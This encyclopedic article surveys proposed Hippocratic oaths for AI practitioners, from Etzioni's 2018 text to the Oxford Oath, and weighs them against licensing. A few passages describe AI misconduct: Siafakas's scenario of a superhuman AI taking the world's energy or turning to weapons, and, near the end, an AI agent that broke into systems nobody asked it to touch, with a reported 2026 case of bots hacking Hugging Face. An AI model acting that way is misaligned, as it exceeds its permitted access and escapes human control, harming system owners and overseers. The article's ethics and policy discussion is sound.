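# Proposals for a Hippocratic oath for AI practitioners

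## The medical oath and the two proposals of 2018

A Hippocratic oath for AI practitioners is a proposed promise of good professional conduct for people who design, train or deploy artificial intelligence (AI) systems. It is modelled on the oath that new doctors take. An oath differs from a code of ethics, which is a set of written standards that members of a professional body need not swear to, and from a licence, which the law can require before a person may do certain work.

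The idea reached a wide public in early 2018. Microsoft raised it in January in a book on AI and society, and in March Oren Etzioni, the computer scientist who then ran the Allen Institute for AI, published a complete oath on the technology news site TechCrunch. Weaver (2020), in *Everything Is Not Terminator: An AI Hippocratic Oath*, describes at least one earlier proposal, from 2004, when Phillip Laplante, a professor of software engineering, adapted the nurses' Nightingale Pledge for software developers. These proposals all drew on medicine, but what doctors swear is less settled than the comparison suggests.

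### What doctors swear

The Hippocratic Oath is a Greek text from about 400 BC. Its author is unknown, but it belongs to a collection of medical writings by followers of the physician Hippocrates. In the translation published by the US National Library of Medicine, the new physician swears by Apollo and other gods to honour his teacher like a parent and to teach the teacher's sons without a fee. He promises to use diet to benefit his patients and to keep their secrets. He will not give anyone a lethal drug or help a woman have an abortion, and he will leave surgery to those trained in it. He asks for a full life and the respect of all men if he keeps the oath, and for the opposite if he breaks it.

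The original Hippocratic oath does not contain the phrase "First, do no harm". Its closest wording is a promise to do patients "no harm or injustice", which comes at the end of a sentence that begins with diet. The oath does not rank this promise above the others.

Sources conflict on how many medical schools use an oath today, but most of the conflict disappears when the ancient text is counted separately from oaths in general. The National Library of Medicine states that most modern schools do not require the Hippocratic Oath. Weaver repeats the point, as does D'Agostino (2022) in *Do scientists need an AI Hippocratic oath?*. *The Hippocratic Oath Today*, a page from the American public broadcaster PBS, puts oath-taking at nearly 100 percent of US schools.

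*Is the Writing on the Wall for Current Medical Oaths?* (Gamble, Holler and colleagues, 2019) reviews six surveys of medical schools in the United States and Canada. In 1928, only 14 of 74 responding schools (19 percent) administered an oath. By 1993, 147 of 150 (98 percent) did, but only one used the original Hippocratic oath. A later survey gathered oaths from 150 of the 153 American and Canadian schools in 2014 and 2015. According to BioEdge's *Promises to keep* (2025), 54.7 percent of those oaths were variants of the Hippocratic oath, while 14.9 percent of schools administered only oaths that students had written. The Association of American Medical Colleges (AAMC), in *The solemn truth about medical oaths*, says that nearly every American medical school graduation includes a public promise, but that no student recites the original oath.

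Oaths have also become more common in British medical schools, from a lower base. An earlier survey found them at half of the schools in 1997. For *Use of the Hippocratic or other professional oaths in UK medical schools*, Green (2017) received replies from 27 of the 32 schools, of which nineteen required an oath at graduation and three more invited students to take one. Green also reports that 43 percent of American schools still use the original text, but the survey he cites, *The Use and Relevance of the Hippocratic Oath in 2015* by Dossabhoy, Feng and Desai, counted the classic oath and modified versions together.

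Louis Lasagna, a dean at Tufts University's medical school, wrote the best-known modern version of the Hippocratic oath in 1964. He removed the gods and the bans on surgery and abortion, and added warmth, prevention and the patient's family. Gamble and colleagues list five schools using it in 1993 and two in 2000, fewer than PBS implies when it describes the text as in use at many schools. Schools adapt it more often than they use it unchanged. In Green's survey, one British school used Lasagna's exact wording, and eight had their own variants, some based on his.

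As medical oaths have become more common, they have lost some of their content. PBS cites the 1993 survey, in which only 14 percent of modern oaths prohibited euthanasia and only 3 percent forbade sexual contact with patients. The ancient text forbids both. Fewer than half of the modern oaths held the swearer accountable for keeping the promise. The ceremony is now nearly universal in medicine, but there is no agreed text for others to copy.

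### Microsoft's two sentences

Microsoft's *The Future Computed* (2018) is about 150 pages long and devotes two sentences of its foreword to the oath. Brad Smith, Microsoft's president, and Harry Shum, who led its AI and research group, wrote the foreword. They begin with privacy law. In 1998 there were hardly any full-time privacy lawyers; twenty years later the profession's main association had over 20,000 members. They expect AI to produce a similar body of specialists and rules, and they think it is "a safe bet" that programmers and researchers will be required to study ethics.

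People remember the next question: "Could we see a Hippocratic Oath for coders like we have for doctors?" Smith and Shum answer, "That could make sense," but they offer no wording for the oath, don't say who would administer it, and attach no consequence to breaking it. Their answer is noticeably less enthusiastic than the one they had just given about ethics courses.

Smith and Shum write more firmly about their six principles, under which AI systems should be fair, reliable and safe, private and secure, inclusive, transparent, and accountable. The foreword does not connect these requirements on systems to an oath, which would bind people. Smith and Shum expected the technology to mature first, then society to reach a consensus on principles, developers to work out best practices, and finally governments to write rules. They thought this would take more than a couple of years and almost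 certainly less than two decades.

They also consider the view that principles and best practices are enough, and call it "unrealistic and even misguided". They argue that some people will use any technology to do harm, as criminals used the postal service for mail fraud and the telegraph for wire fraud, and that only a new generation of laws can deal with such people. The argument applies at least as strongly to an oath, since a fraudster will refuse to swear it or will break it.

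*Should Data Scientists Adhere to a Hippocratic Oath?* (Simonite, 2018), a February article in *Wired*, described the book as arguing for binding coders to a pledge like the physicians', though Smith's foreword had said only that an oath "could make sense". Within months Smith himself went further. On a visit to Singapore later in 2018, reported in Microsoft's *Technology, ethics and the law*, he conceded that the six principles did not do everything the world would need. For that reason, he told his audience, "we have started to call for" a Hippocratic Oath for coders, which would ask designers to ensure that AI does no harm.

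Smith qualified the call for an oath in the same speech. He warned that if the world agrees on ethics and does nothing else, "only ethical people will design AI systems ethically", so the principles have to become law. He made the same case in July at RISE, a technology conference in Hong Kong. According to Microsoft's *5 takeaways from Brad Smith's speech at the RISE conference*, he described the oath as something that students and professors were trying to create, and legislation as the only way to ensure ethical AI for everyone. His enthusiasm for the oath varied between occasions, but he consistently insisted on law and seems never to have meant the oath to replace regulation.

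### Etzioni's text

Etzioni supplied the wording that Microsoft had left out. VentureBeat (2018), a technology news site, reported the following week that he had come across the idea in Smith and Shum's book. His reason, which Weaver quotes, was that power over life and death was once concentrated in the hands of doctors and that "the builders of AI software" now increasingly share the burden. He rewrote Lasagna's version clause by clause, and Weaver prints both texts in full.

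| Subject | Lasagna's version (1964) | Etzioni's text (2018) |
|---|---|---|
| Predecessors | Respect the gains of earlier physicians; share knowledge gladly | The same, for scientists and engineers |
| The "twin traps" | Overtreatment and therapeutic nihilism | Over-optimism and uninformed pessimism |
| Art and science | Warmth and sympathy may outweigh the knife or the drug | "human concerns outweigh technological ones" |
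| Ignorance | No shame in saying "I know not"; call in colleagues | Absent |
| Life and death | Humility about the doctor's power to take a life | Humility about AI's power to take a life, and about AI's limitations |
| Playing God | "I must not play at God" | The same, "nor let my technology do so" |
| Privacy | Respect the privacy of patients | Respect the privacy of humans and their personal data |
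| The person affected | A sick human being, more than a fever chart | Human beings, more than "mere zeros and ones" |
| Prevention | "I will prevent disease whenever I can" | "My AI will prevent harm whenever it can" |
| Fairness | Absent | Consider historical bias and new inequality |
| Replacing people | Absent | "My AI" will seek to collaborate with people and not supplant them |
| Society | Special obligations to all, the infirm included | Special obligations to all |
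| Closing | A blessing on those who keep the oath | Absent |

Much of what Etzioni kept from the medical oath applies easily to AI practitioners. The promise to share knowledge is an exception, because the medical profession expects doctors to pass on techniques, but programmers often work under contracts that forbid it.

The "twin traps" are less concrete in Etzioni's oath than in Lasagna's. Lasagna's traps are things a doctor does, treating too much or giving up on treatment, and a colleague could spot either in the patient's notes. Etzioni's are attitudes toward technology, and it is not obvious what an engineer would have to do to break a promise to avoid over-optimism.

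The fairness clause is the most specific of the new clauses. It commits the practitioner to considering how a system can perpetuate old biases through "blind extrapolation from past data to future predictions", and how it can create new inequality, economic or otherwise. This describes a mechanism that a developer can look for. The privacy clause is more an adaptation than an addition, and Lasagna's grammar does not fit it well. Patients tell doctors things in confidence, so Lasagna could sensibly write that their problems "are not disclosed to me that the world may know". Etzioni puts AI systems in the doctor's place, presumably meaning that people do not hand over their data to see it made public. His clause leaves open whether a company may train a system on the data in the first place.

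Two of Etzioni's omissions matter more than the rest. In Lasagna's oath, doctors promise to admit when they don't know something and to call in someone who knows more. Etzioni dropped this, although AI builders especially need it because, as Weaver points out, they often cannot explain their own systems' outputs. Etzioni's reference to "the limitations of AI" partly covers this, but a tool's limitations differ from gaps in its maker's competence, and practitioners do not promise to ask for help.

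The other omission is the ending. The Greek oath closed with a blessing on those who kept it and a curse on those who broke it. Lasagna cut the curse and kept the blessing, so his doctor hopes to be "respected while I live and remembered with affection thereafter". Etzioni cut both, so his text attaches no consequence to keeping or breaking the oath. Most modern medical oaths carry no penalty either.

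Most of the clauses in Etzioni's oath begin with "I" and bind the speaker, but two begin "My AI will" and have the speaker vouch for a machine's behaviour. Lasagna's "I will prevent disease whenever I can" is a promise of effort, so a doctor who tries and fails has kept his word. A developer who swears that "My AI will prevent harm whenever it can" may take every precaution and still see the system do the wrong thing. It is unclear whether that developer has broken the oath, or whose AI "my AI" is when hundreds of people have worked on it. Weaver's general complaint was that the medical model shows through in places where the language suits doctors better. These two clauses suggest that Etzioni also made the opposite mistake, sometimes losing track of what a person can promise when he departed from that model.

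Etzioni suggested that universities require students to recite the oath before they graduate, much as medicine does. Every doctor has to go through medical school, but Weaver observes that nobody has to graduate from any particular school to become an AI developer, so there is no single point at which nearly all developers could take an oath.

### Reception

VentureBeat endorsed the proposal within days. Its AI writer, Khari Johnson, was writing in a week when an Uber self-driving car had killed a pedestrian in Arizona and Facebook was facing the Cambridge Analytica scandal. Google's work on drone footage for the Pentagon had also recently come to light. Johnson called an oath a "low-tech potential starting point" and wanted the Allen Institute, the industry group Partnership on AI and others to agree on the basics. His own examples were plainer than Etzioni's and included "don't make AI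 that kills people". He acknowledged that not everyone would accept Etzioni's main tenets and that an oath might not affect what developers in other countries built.

In May, *A Hippocratic Oath for technology* (Landy, 2018) adapted five passages of Lasagna's version for the technology industry at large, without mentioning Etzioni. Landy was a critical care physician who had co-founded a technology company and had sworn Lasagna's version as a student. He wrote that technology companies promise to change the world without expecting to answer for the changes. In contrast to Etzioni, he kept the closing blessing and thought its line about earning respect could bring in accountability.

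In a speech in Singapore, Smith said that his book had led students around the world to get together and "design different versions of this oath". He welcomed the variety because drafting an oath got people to define an ethical future for themselves. He didn't name any of these groups or say how many there were.

A small school in Barcelona came closest to putting the proposals into practice. The Sociable's *AI academy asks students to sign ethical contract akin to Hippocratic Oath* (2019) describes The Academy.ai, a start-up that ran a course over fifteen Saturdays and required applicants to sign an eleven-line pledge before admission. Several lines echo Etzioni. Students promise to "preserve human concerns over technological ones", to consider "historical and new bias", and to create conditions that reduce inequality, where Etzioni had warned against conditions that increase it. The line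 "My AI models will be designed to prevent harm" improves on his wording by putting the duty back on the designer, but the words "at all costs" make that duty impossible to meet.

The pledge goes beyond Etzioni's proposal in one respect, with a promise to "disobey unjust requests". Jan Carbonell, the academy's chief executive, had worked in consulting and had seen how far people could push ethical codes. He claimed that the academy could track whether former students kept the contract, but he did not explain how. Weaver thought the whole document was too altruistic to be realistic in the profession, or even desirable.

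Etzioni was still making his case in February 2020, when he discussed it publicly with Mark Hill, a computer scientist who chaired the Computing Community Consortium, at the American Association for the Advancement of Science meeting in Seattle. The discussion became a SETI Institute radio programme, *AI: Where Does It End?* (2020), and the first of its three segments was about the oath. When D'Agostino asked researchers and technology professionals about an AI oath in 2022, some called it a necessity and others thought it too simple to be useful.

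No university or employer appears to have adopted Etzioni's text, though several universities have their graduates take a differently worded oath or pledge in computing. The largest clear case is Khoury College, the computing school of Northeastern University in Boston, where all graduates read an Oath for Computing Professionals aloud. Posner (2026), in *At the water's edge, Khoury College's 2026 graduates reflect, revel, and reimagine*, says the college introduced the oath in September 2022 and counts more than 1,500 students at the 2026 ceremonies. The college's dean, Mynatt (2024), in *Computer science students must be taught to consider social effects*, describes it as modelled on the Hippocratic oath and does not mention Etzioni. The wording supports her account. The oath ends with a wish to uphold the "finest traditions of my field" and to "long experience the joy of inventing the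 future". Those phrases come from Lasagna's closing blessing, which Etzioni had cut, so the college must have worked from the medical text or from another adaptation of it.

Other pledges have different origins. Computing graduates at Rice take one that dates from 2011, according to Rice University's *'It's about what you do with what you learn'*, and Boston University (2025) presented its own Data Science Pledge to that year's graduates. In September 2026, Microsoft released a draft Humanist AI Code of Conduct that addresses the conduct of models rather than coders, according to Revell's (2026) *Microsoft unveils code of conduct for AI models as safety concerns mount*.

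## The case for an oath

Most people who have argued for an AI oath since Etzioni do not build AI. Hannah Fry, who called for one in 2019, was a mathematician at University College London. John Frank Weaver, who wrote ten promises for developers in 2020, is a lawyer. Nikolaos Siafakas, a lung specialist at the University of Crete, published an oath for AI scientists in 2021, and Dana Suskind, a surgeon at the University of Chicago, proposed a "Hinton Oath" in 2025. The newest text, the Oxford Oath, comes from a theology project, although engineers prompted it. These advocates wanted an oath for different reasons, some much better than others.

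### Power over other people

Doctors swear an oath because they hold power over their patients, and Suskind argues that AI engineers now hold at least as much. In *AI Engineers Need Their Own Hippocratic Oath. Here's What It Should Say* (2025), she describes her son's white coat ceremony, where parents who were physicians stood and recited the oath with their children. She writes that AI engineers graduate without any such pledge. She is probably right about most of the field, though Northeastern's computing graduates are an exception. She named her oath after Geoffrey Hinton, the Nobel laureate and AI pioneer who has warned that people could lose control of the systems they design.

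Suskind's medical evidence for the comparison is weak. She writes that every algorithmic recommendation reshapes connections in the brain, and that medicine would carefully study a drug with such effects. But any experience a person remembers, including reading a newspaper, changes the brain. Her better evidence is the range of decisions AI now affects, from diagnosis to hiring and the courts.

A doctor usually meets the patient, while an AI developer may never meet the people a system affects. Valerie Pasquarella, an environmental scientist whom D'Agostino interviewed, sees this distance as a reason for an oath, because nothing in developers' daily work reminds them of those people. Müller, Chiodo and Franklin (2022), in *A Hippocratic Oath for Mathematicians?*, ask who a mathematician's "patient" would be. They find part of an answer in the law of negligence. In *MacPherson v. Buick*, an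 American court held a car maker liable to a driver whose wheel had collapsed, although he had bought the car from a dealer. Makers owe a duty of care to strangers whom they can reasonably foresee harming. This supports Suskind's view that engineers are responsible for people they never see, but it also means that the law can impose the duty without an oath.

### Keeping ethics in mind

Fry argued for an oath because of how mathematicians are educated. Medical students learn about ethics from their first day, she said, while in mathematics it is "a bolt-on at best". She wanted ethics to be "at the forefront of your mind in every step you take". In Lab News' *The hidden power of mathematics*, an interview from the same year, she said people were underestimating the "profound and irreversible impact" of algorithms on society. She called for an oath for mathematicians and data scientists but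 does not seem to have written one.

The argument is plausible because developers make many small choices that no regulator will see, such as which data to leave out or how many errors to tolerate. Weaver makes the same point about his own oath, writing that its considerations might exist in developers' minds rather than in law, but that the mind is frequently "a more effective place for them to be".

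A good reminder should name a temptation that comes with the job. For example, after the financial crisis of 2007–2008, Emanuel Derman and Paul Wilmott wrote an oath for financial modellers, who can be tempted to trust a model because it is elegant. The modeller promises to remember that "I didn't make the world, and it doesn't satisfy my equations", and to give nobody false comfort about a model's accuracy. Müller and colleagues reprint the oath.

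Some of Weaver's ten promises work in the same way. Developers promise to put the people their work affects ahead of its technical achievements, to use personal information only in ways people have agreed to, and to do their best to remove bias. Weaver uses the phrase "my work" throughout to stress that the AI is separate from the developers but that they own it. This avoids the problem Etzioni had with "My AI will".

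Two of the promises in Weaver's oath are too demanding. Developers swear to understand how their work functions "in all ways" and to be able to explain how it produces any particular output. Weaver himself observes that they often cannot do this. Anyone who trains a large neural network would either break the oath at once or learn to read it loosely, which an oath should not encourage.

Mitchell and Ross (2019), in *A Hippocratic Oath for data science?*, replied to Fry that good intentions were not the main thing missing. Their example was sentencing software that disproportionately recommended jail for poor and minority defendants. Minorities were overrepresented in the prison records used to train it, and the software reproduced the pattern. They wrote that a pledge might have helped the designers, but that teaching them about biased samples might have been enough. Because a degree can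 cover only so much, they would teach data literacy first.

This is a strong reply to anyone who wants an oath instead of training, but a weaker one to Fry, who wanted ethics taught throughout. But her argument depends mostly on the teaching, which a university could introduce without an oath. Müller and colleagues take a similar view of medicine, where the oath is a memorable reminder of a much larger system of training, standards and discipline. Mathematicians have no such system for an oath to remind them of.

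### A shared promise and the means to refuse

The Oxford Oath is meant to rely less on the individual's memory and more on colleagues. Lyndon Drake, an Oxford college chaplain with a doctorate in AI, leads the project's daily work. In *Why does the world need an AI Oath?* (2026), he points out that the vast majority of people who work in AI have little control over what their employers do but make moral decisions every day. He hopes to build an ethos from the bottom up. In an interview quoted in the University of Oxford's *Oxford University Theologians Featured in EL PAÍS*, he says that once a community has signed an oath, "we can question each other" about actions that contradict it.

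The best argument for an oath seems to be that it would strengthen an engineer's position when she objects to a project. A manager can treat a lone objection as a personal scruple, but if the whole team has made the same promise in public, she can point to it, and the others have to explain why it does not apply. Siafakas hopes for something similar when he lists, among eleven benefits of an oath, that it could protect scientists from misuse by malicious employers, corporations or governments.

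An oath can help practitioners object to a project only if it rules something out. The Oxford Oath has no explicit prohibitions. Its swearers make nine commitments under the headings of disposition, vision and responsibility, and a tenth to uphold the oath, all beginning "I will". They promise to bring "optimism and caution" to their work, make it governable, embed "appropriate truthfulness" in it and build with restraint. An engineer could cite the promise of governable work against a system that nobody can supervise, but she would probably find it harder to stop a project by citing "worthy motivations and objects of attention".

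The open letter that serves as the oath's preamble addresses refusal. Its signatories promise that when conscience and professional demands conflict, they "will exercise wisdom in giving voice to conscience", and they acknowledge that people differ widely in their freedom to speak out. This is more realistic than The Academy.ai's promise to "disobey unjust requests", and more useful to a junior engineer who depends on her salary, but it commits her to very little.

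Suskind and Siafakas propose plainer wording. Suskind's oath has engineers promise not to create tools that people cannot oversee, control or reverse, or systems designed to deceive, including deepfakes. Siafakas's has scientists promise never to develop autonomous, nuclear, biological, chemical or other lethal weapons. But read literally, Suskind's oath would stop an engineer from working on any model whose weights a company means to publish, because nobody can recall the weights once people have downloaded them. Siafakas's would exclude everyone who works on weapons for a national defence ministry. Many people would decline to swear on those terms, and without them the oaths could do little to form a shared culture.

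The Oxford group has not yet faced that difficulty, because its oath is still a draft. People in industry had approached Oxford's theology faculty for ethical guidance, and the Oxford Collaboration on Theology and Artificial Intelligence (OCTAI), funded by the John Templeton Foundation, took up the idea. OCTAI's *Looking Ahead* (2025) dates the drafting workshop to 22 and 23 September 2025. The group then put the text online, in *Oxford Oath and open letter text*, and invited anyone to propose changes. People taking the oath can begin it either "in the presence of God" or "in the light of truth and my conscience".

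In June 2026 Drake said that the group would spend some months on the oath, since an oath ought to last, before trying to form a fellowship of people who had professed it. In the meantime people can sign OCTAI's *Oxford Open Letter on AI*, which has 97 confirmed signatories, though they have not sworn the oath.

An earlier attempt suggests how hard it is to attract signatories. Operations researchers, who use mathematics to plan things like logistics, have had their own "Oath of Prometheus", but Müller and colleagues report that only 75 had signed it by 2009. With so few signatories, an engineer is unlikely to have a colleague who has made the same promise. Medicine also has the advantage of age, because new doctors swear what their teachers swore. Suskind could recite an oath with her son, which no AI engineer's parents can do yet.

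### Acting before the law does

In *Do we need a Hippocratic Oath for artificial intelligence scientists?* (2021), Siafakas predicts that AI will reach human ability within decades and then quickly improve itself well beyond it. He argues that people have to establish control before such a system exists, because it might take the world's energy for its own use or turn to nuclear or biological weapons. He thinks that stressing scientists' personal responsibility would achieve this "faster and more efficiently".

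He also suggests why earlier oaths for scientists, including proposals by the philosopher Karl Popper and the physicist Joseph Rotblat, never caught on. They may have come too late, after nuclear weapons had been produced and used, when nobody could stop the arms race. AI scientists have seen the danger in advance, so their oath could still come in time.

An oath needs no legislature, and even people who favour other remedies worry that governments are too slow. Sharma (2025), in *AI's Hippocratic Oath*, proposes licences for engineers but argues that government lacks the agility and expertise to deal with AI alone. Oaths have not proved faster since 2021, however. The European Commission proposed its AI Act that year, when Siafakas's article appeared, and the Act entered into force in 2024, though many of its duties start later. Siafakas's oath was still a proposal then. Anyone can write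 an oath quickly, but universities, employers and professional societies then have to adopt it one by one, and no legislature can set them a deadline.

Siafakas concedes that personal responsibility alone will not deter unethical uses of AI. He therefore also wants ethics committees, world institutions to define malpractice, regulators with influence over research funding, and perhaps an international treaty that a world court would enforce. These additions further weaken the argument, because most of them would take longer to establish than an ordinary law.

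### The texts compared

| Proposal | Who swears | What they promise | If they break the promise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fry (2019) | Mathematicians and data scientists | No text | No sanction |
| Weaver (2020) | New staff who work with AI in companies, universities and government agencies | Ten duties, among them to explain outputs, reduce harm and bias, and respect consent over personal data | Breach of employment terms, if the oath is in the staff handbook |
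| Siafakas (2021) | Students and scientists in AI, robotics, computing and logic | Safe and beneficial AI; no lethal weapons, data poisoning or cyberwar; help with the climate and space travel | Loss of the right to work in AI (in his article, not in the oath itself) |
| Suskind (2025) | AI engineers | Nine promises, among them to name the sources of training data and to build nothing deceptive or uncontrollable | No sanction |
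| Oxford Oath (draft, from 2025) | Scientists, engineers and others in the industry | Humility, governable work, truthfulness, restraint and the common good | No formal sanction; fellow signatories may question them |

Only Weaver and Siafakas foresee a sanction, and neither writes it into the oath. Weaver's is the more practical. He wants employers to require the oath from new staff and print it in the employee handbook, whose terms typically become conditions of employment. The oath would then bind the developer legally, though only towards the employer. This would work against a careless employee but do little when the employer asks developers to cut corners, because no company is likely to discipline a developer for obeying it. A developer who refused would still be in a better position citing the company's own handbook than citing her conscience.

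Siafakas's penalty, the loss of a licence, can't be applied to most AI scientists because they don't need a licence to work. He writes that they might swear the oath when they earn their "licence to practise", as doctors do. His oath also has the widest scope and the most unusual demands. Scientists swear to prevent misconduct "even if my life is in danger" and to use AI to improve space travel, which is unrelated to the work of someone who builds software to read X-rays.

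Some of Suskind's promises concern matters that the swearer does not control. An engineer at a large company, for example, usually cannot publish the sources of its training data, even if she sincerely promised to. Suskind calls her text a starting place for people who know the field better than she does. She might also have kept her own profession's promise to say "I know not" and call in colleagues. She quotes it from the doctor's oath but, like Etzioni, leaves it out of the engineers' version.

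### Where supporters disagree and what they concede

Supporters disagree about how many oaths there should be. Siafakas told D'Agostino that a single universal oath would do more to give AI scientists common values, as he believes the Hippocratic Oath did for doctors. Spiros Margaris, a venture capitalist, thought it impossible to define the ultimate oath and would allow any number of them. Siafakas's position is stronger if the main purpose is to let colleagues hold each other to a promise, because they need to have made the same one. But D'Agostino notes that people come to AI from fields as different as farming, finance and the military, and an oath that suits all of them will probably be vague.

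Alfonso Novo, a Spanish theologian who admires the Oxford Oath, warns in Fundación Pablo VI's *El juramento de Oxford para profesionales de la IA* that it offers many principles but little practical guidance. He thinks it could become an empty gesture without concrete criteria for decisions inside companies. He also doubts that a text from one academic and theological setting will appeal to the whole field.

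Pasquarella called digital oaths a step in the right direction but "challenging to implement", and wondered whether professional certificates could serve part of the same purpose. Under one idea in D'Agostino's article, research funders would give a promise more force by making applicants sign a statement on trustworthy AI before they receive any money. Two of her other interviewees were unpersuaded. John Nosta, who sat on a Google health advisory board, thought an oath was more of a "feel good" tactic than a solution, and compared AI to fire, which people manage with legislation and insurance. The computer scientist Daniel Roy found the analogy with medicine "too impoverished" to guide AI research.

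Most supporters accept that an oath must be accompanied by laws. Drake says society needs both a shared moral framework and laws such as the AI Act. Siafakas acknowledges that the Hippocratic Oath did not prevent the crimes of Nazi doctors or the Tuskegee study, in which American researchers left Black men with syphilis untreated. Cathy O'Neil, who wrote *Weapons of Math Destruction*, a book on the harm that algorithms do, thinks data scientists should have an oath. She also thinks an oath is insufficient because "data scientists are not corporations", an objection that none of these texts answers.

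## The case against an oath, and licensing as an alternative

The main weakness of an AI oath is that most practitioners are employees, and an employer can dismiss someone who refuses an order. O'Neil's remark that data scientists are not corporations points to this problem. Critics add that nobody could punish practitioners for breaking the oath and that the people AI systems harm have had little say in its contents. Chinmayi Sharma, a law professor at Fordham University, proposes licensing AI engineers to address many of these objections.

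### Workers and the companies that employ them

One of O'Neil's stories shows why she wanted an oath despite her doubts. She told Upchurch, in *To work for society, data scientists need a hippocratic oath with teeth*, about a statistician who had built software for a state prison system to predict which prisoners would reoffend. He said he would never use race as an input, but he sometimes used zip codes because they made the predictions more accurate. In segregated cities, a zip code can reveal much of what race would. Nobody at the prison system told him which inputs were acceptable. He did not feel responsible for the results, since he had only built the algorithm and others decided how to use it.

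This man was free to choose but did not see that the choice was an ethical one. An oath might have helped him, provided he also understood what a zip code reveals. O'Neil's objection concerns people who do see the problem but have a boss who does not care, and she says such people "get fired".

O'Neil therefore proposes enforcement against companies. Outside auditors would ask whether an algorithm improves on the human process it replaces, whom it fails, and whether it works for society as a whole. They would also fill in an "ethical matrix", a table of everyone the algorithm affects and what each of them fears. For the prison software, the judge fears freeing someone dangerous, and the defendant fears being punished for a crime he was never going to commit. A regulator like the US Food and Drug Administration would enforce the tests, with penalties that could threaten a company's existence.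 O'Neil proposes no penalty for a data scientist who breaks the oath. She disclosed that she had started an auditing company herself.

Mannell, Fordyce and Jethani (2023), in *Oaths and the ethics of automated data*, call an oath for data science an individual solution to systemic problems. They think it would do little to protect users, would mostly penalise workers, and would shift responsibility away from those who profit from the data. They also think it is unclear how anyone would punish a breach, because people who handle data, unlike doctors, have no clear professional identity.

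The objections that an oath is unenforceable and that it is unfair to workers are hard to reconcile. If nobody can punish a breach, the oath cannot penalise workers much, though a company could still blame a scandal on an engineer who had broken her word. The oath could also hurt workers if their employer enforced it, as under Weaver's plan to print it in the staff handbook. The first objection therefore applies mainly to an oath with no enforcement, and the second to an oath enforced by an employer.

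Mannell and colleagues also argue that harm is hard to define in data work, and that people have been slow to acknowledge it, so a promise to "do no harm" means little. Sharma gives an example in an interview on a Fordham University blog. If social media made depression more likely, the effect would show up only in figures for large numbers of users, which the companies hold. A doctor can at least see how the patient is doing. But this objection applies more to the phrase "do no harm" than to oaths in general. A promise to keep no data without a reason, for example, does not depend on a definition of harm.

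Even these critics think that proposals for oaths can prompt cultural change in the technology industry, though they think other regulation is necessary too. Smith welcomed the students' drafts for a similar reason, which would hold even if nobody ever swore an oath.

Brent Mittelstadt, an ethicist at Oxford, had already compared AI development with medicine in *Principles alone cannot guarantee ethical AI* (2019). His target was the many published lists of AI principles, but the argument applies equally to oaths. He identified four things that medicine has and AI development lacks:

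- common aims, with a duty to put the patient's interests first
- a long professional history that has settled much of what good conduct is
- proven methods for turning principles into practice
- legal and professional bodies that hold people to account

Medicine did not always have these things. According to a history of American medicine that Sharma cites, perhaps half of Harvard's medical students in the mid-1800s could not write, and some surgeons who dropped their instruments kept using them without sterilising them. Doctors raised their standards after a wave of malpractice suits. Mittelstadt himself suggested licensing developers of high-risk AI. The difference in aims is probably the hardest to remove. A hospital and its patient both want the patient to recover, but a technology company can profit from a product that is bad for its users.

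### Who writes the oath

Virginia Eubanks, who wrote *Automating Inequality*, a book about automated systems and the poor, raised a different problem in February 2018, when data scientists had just met to draft ethical principles for their field: most of the drafters came from industry and academia. Eubanks agreed that practitioners should lead the work on their own code, but she thought they could also learn from the targets of the "most invasive and punitive" systems. Families had repeatedly told her how digital tools worsened bias and violated their rights.

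One draft principle supports her case. Under it, data scientists were to remove data on race, gender, disability and religion where possible. O'Neil's statistician had removed race but then used zip codes, which can stand in for it. Someone from a heavily policed neighbourhood might have spotted this gap sooner than the drafters did.

Eubanks wrote an alternative, the "Oath of Digital Non-Harm". Like Etzioni, who published his text a month later, she started from Lasagna's version, but she changed who the promises are for. Where Lasagna's doctor respects earlier physicians, Eubanks's data scientist respects all people as "experts in their own lives" and shares the benefits of knowledge with them. Swearers also promise:

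- to build tools that remove obstacles between people and the resources they need
- not to add to the disadvantage that racism, classism and other forms of oppression have created
- to "design with history in mind", because ignoring a long record of punishing the poor makes harm predictable
- to link data systems to meet human needs and not for surveillance
- to collect no data for its own sake, and not to keep it "just because I can"
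- to put informed consent before convenience of design
- to design no system that overturns an established legal right of the poor
- to remember that the technology is aimed at human beings

Several of these clauses are easier to check than anything in Etzioni's text. A lawyer could say whether a new benefits system removes a right to appeal, and an auditor could find data that nobody uses. But the consent clause is very strict, and seems to rule out training a model on web text, whose writers never agreed to that use. And although Eubanks drew on what families had told her, she wrote the oath herself, so she has not quite answered her own question about who should take part.

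### What Sharma would license

Despite the title of her article, Sharma is more interested in institutions than in the wording of an oath. She would require engineers to have a licence to build commercial AI products. To get one, they would have to complete standardised training and demonstrate competence. Professional bodies would write and update technical and ethical standards, and a tribunal could fine, suspend or expel engineers who broke them.

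Sharma opens with the rush to build AI tools for COVID-19. Developers produced hundreds within months, some in under four weeks. One review tested 62 models for diagnosing the disease or predicting its course and found none fit for clinical use. The reviewers blamed basic errors in training and testing, but hospitals were already using some of the tools. Sharma argues that such errors would be malpractice if practitioners were licensed.

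Malpractice is a special kind of negligence. In an ordinary negligence case, the jury decides what a reasonable person would have done and may ignore customary practice. In a malpractice case, the jury must judge the defendant by what competent members of the profession do, as explained by expert witnesses. This standard would help careful engineers, because they could defend a choice that respectable colleagues would also have made, even if it is a minority view. Careless engineers would be liable to strangers harmed by their work and could not disclaim that liability by contract. Courts have refused to treat computing as a profession in this sense, partly because it has no licences.

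Peer discipline could also settle who is responsible for a system that hundreds of people built, a question Etzioni's "My AI" left open. Sharma cites the 1981 collapse of a hotel walkway in Kansas City, which killed 114 people. The main engineer had approved an unsafe change and argued that each engineer was responsible only for his own part. The American Society of Civil Engineers held instead that whoever seals the final design is responsible for all of it. An AI profession could adopt the same rule and make whoever approves a release responsible for everything from the training data to the safety tests.

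### An order to release an unsafe system

Suppose an engineer works on an AI agent that can browse the web and use other people's software. In tests, it has twice broken into systems nobody asked it to touch. Her manager wants to release it on Friday because a competitor is about to launch something similar. Something like this may already have happened. In *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, Duball relays a *New York Times* report that OpenAI ignored staff concerns about cybersecurity months before its bots hacked the technology company Hugging Face in the summer of 2026.

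A practitioner bound only by an oath can tell her manager that releasing an AI agent would break her word, and ask colleagues who swore the same oath to support her. Their support would make it harder for the manager to proceed. Without it, he can give the job to someone else and, in most of the United States, dismiss her unless a whistleblower law protects her. If she gives in and releases the agent, she breaks her promise but faces no penalty.

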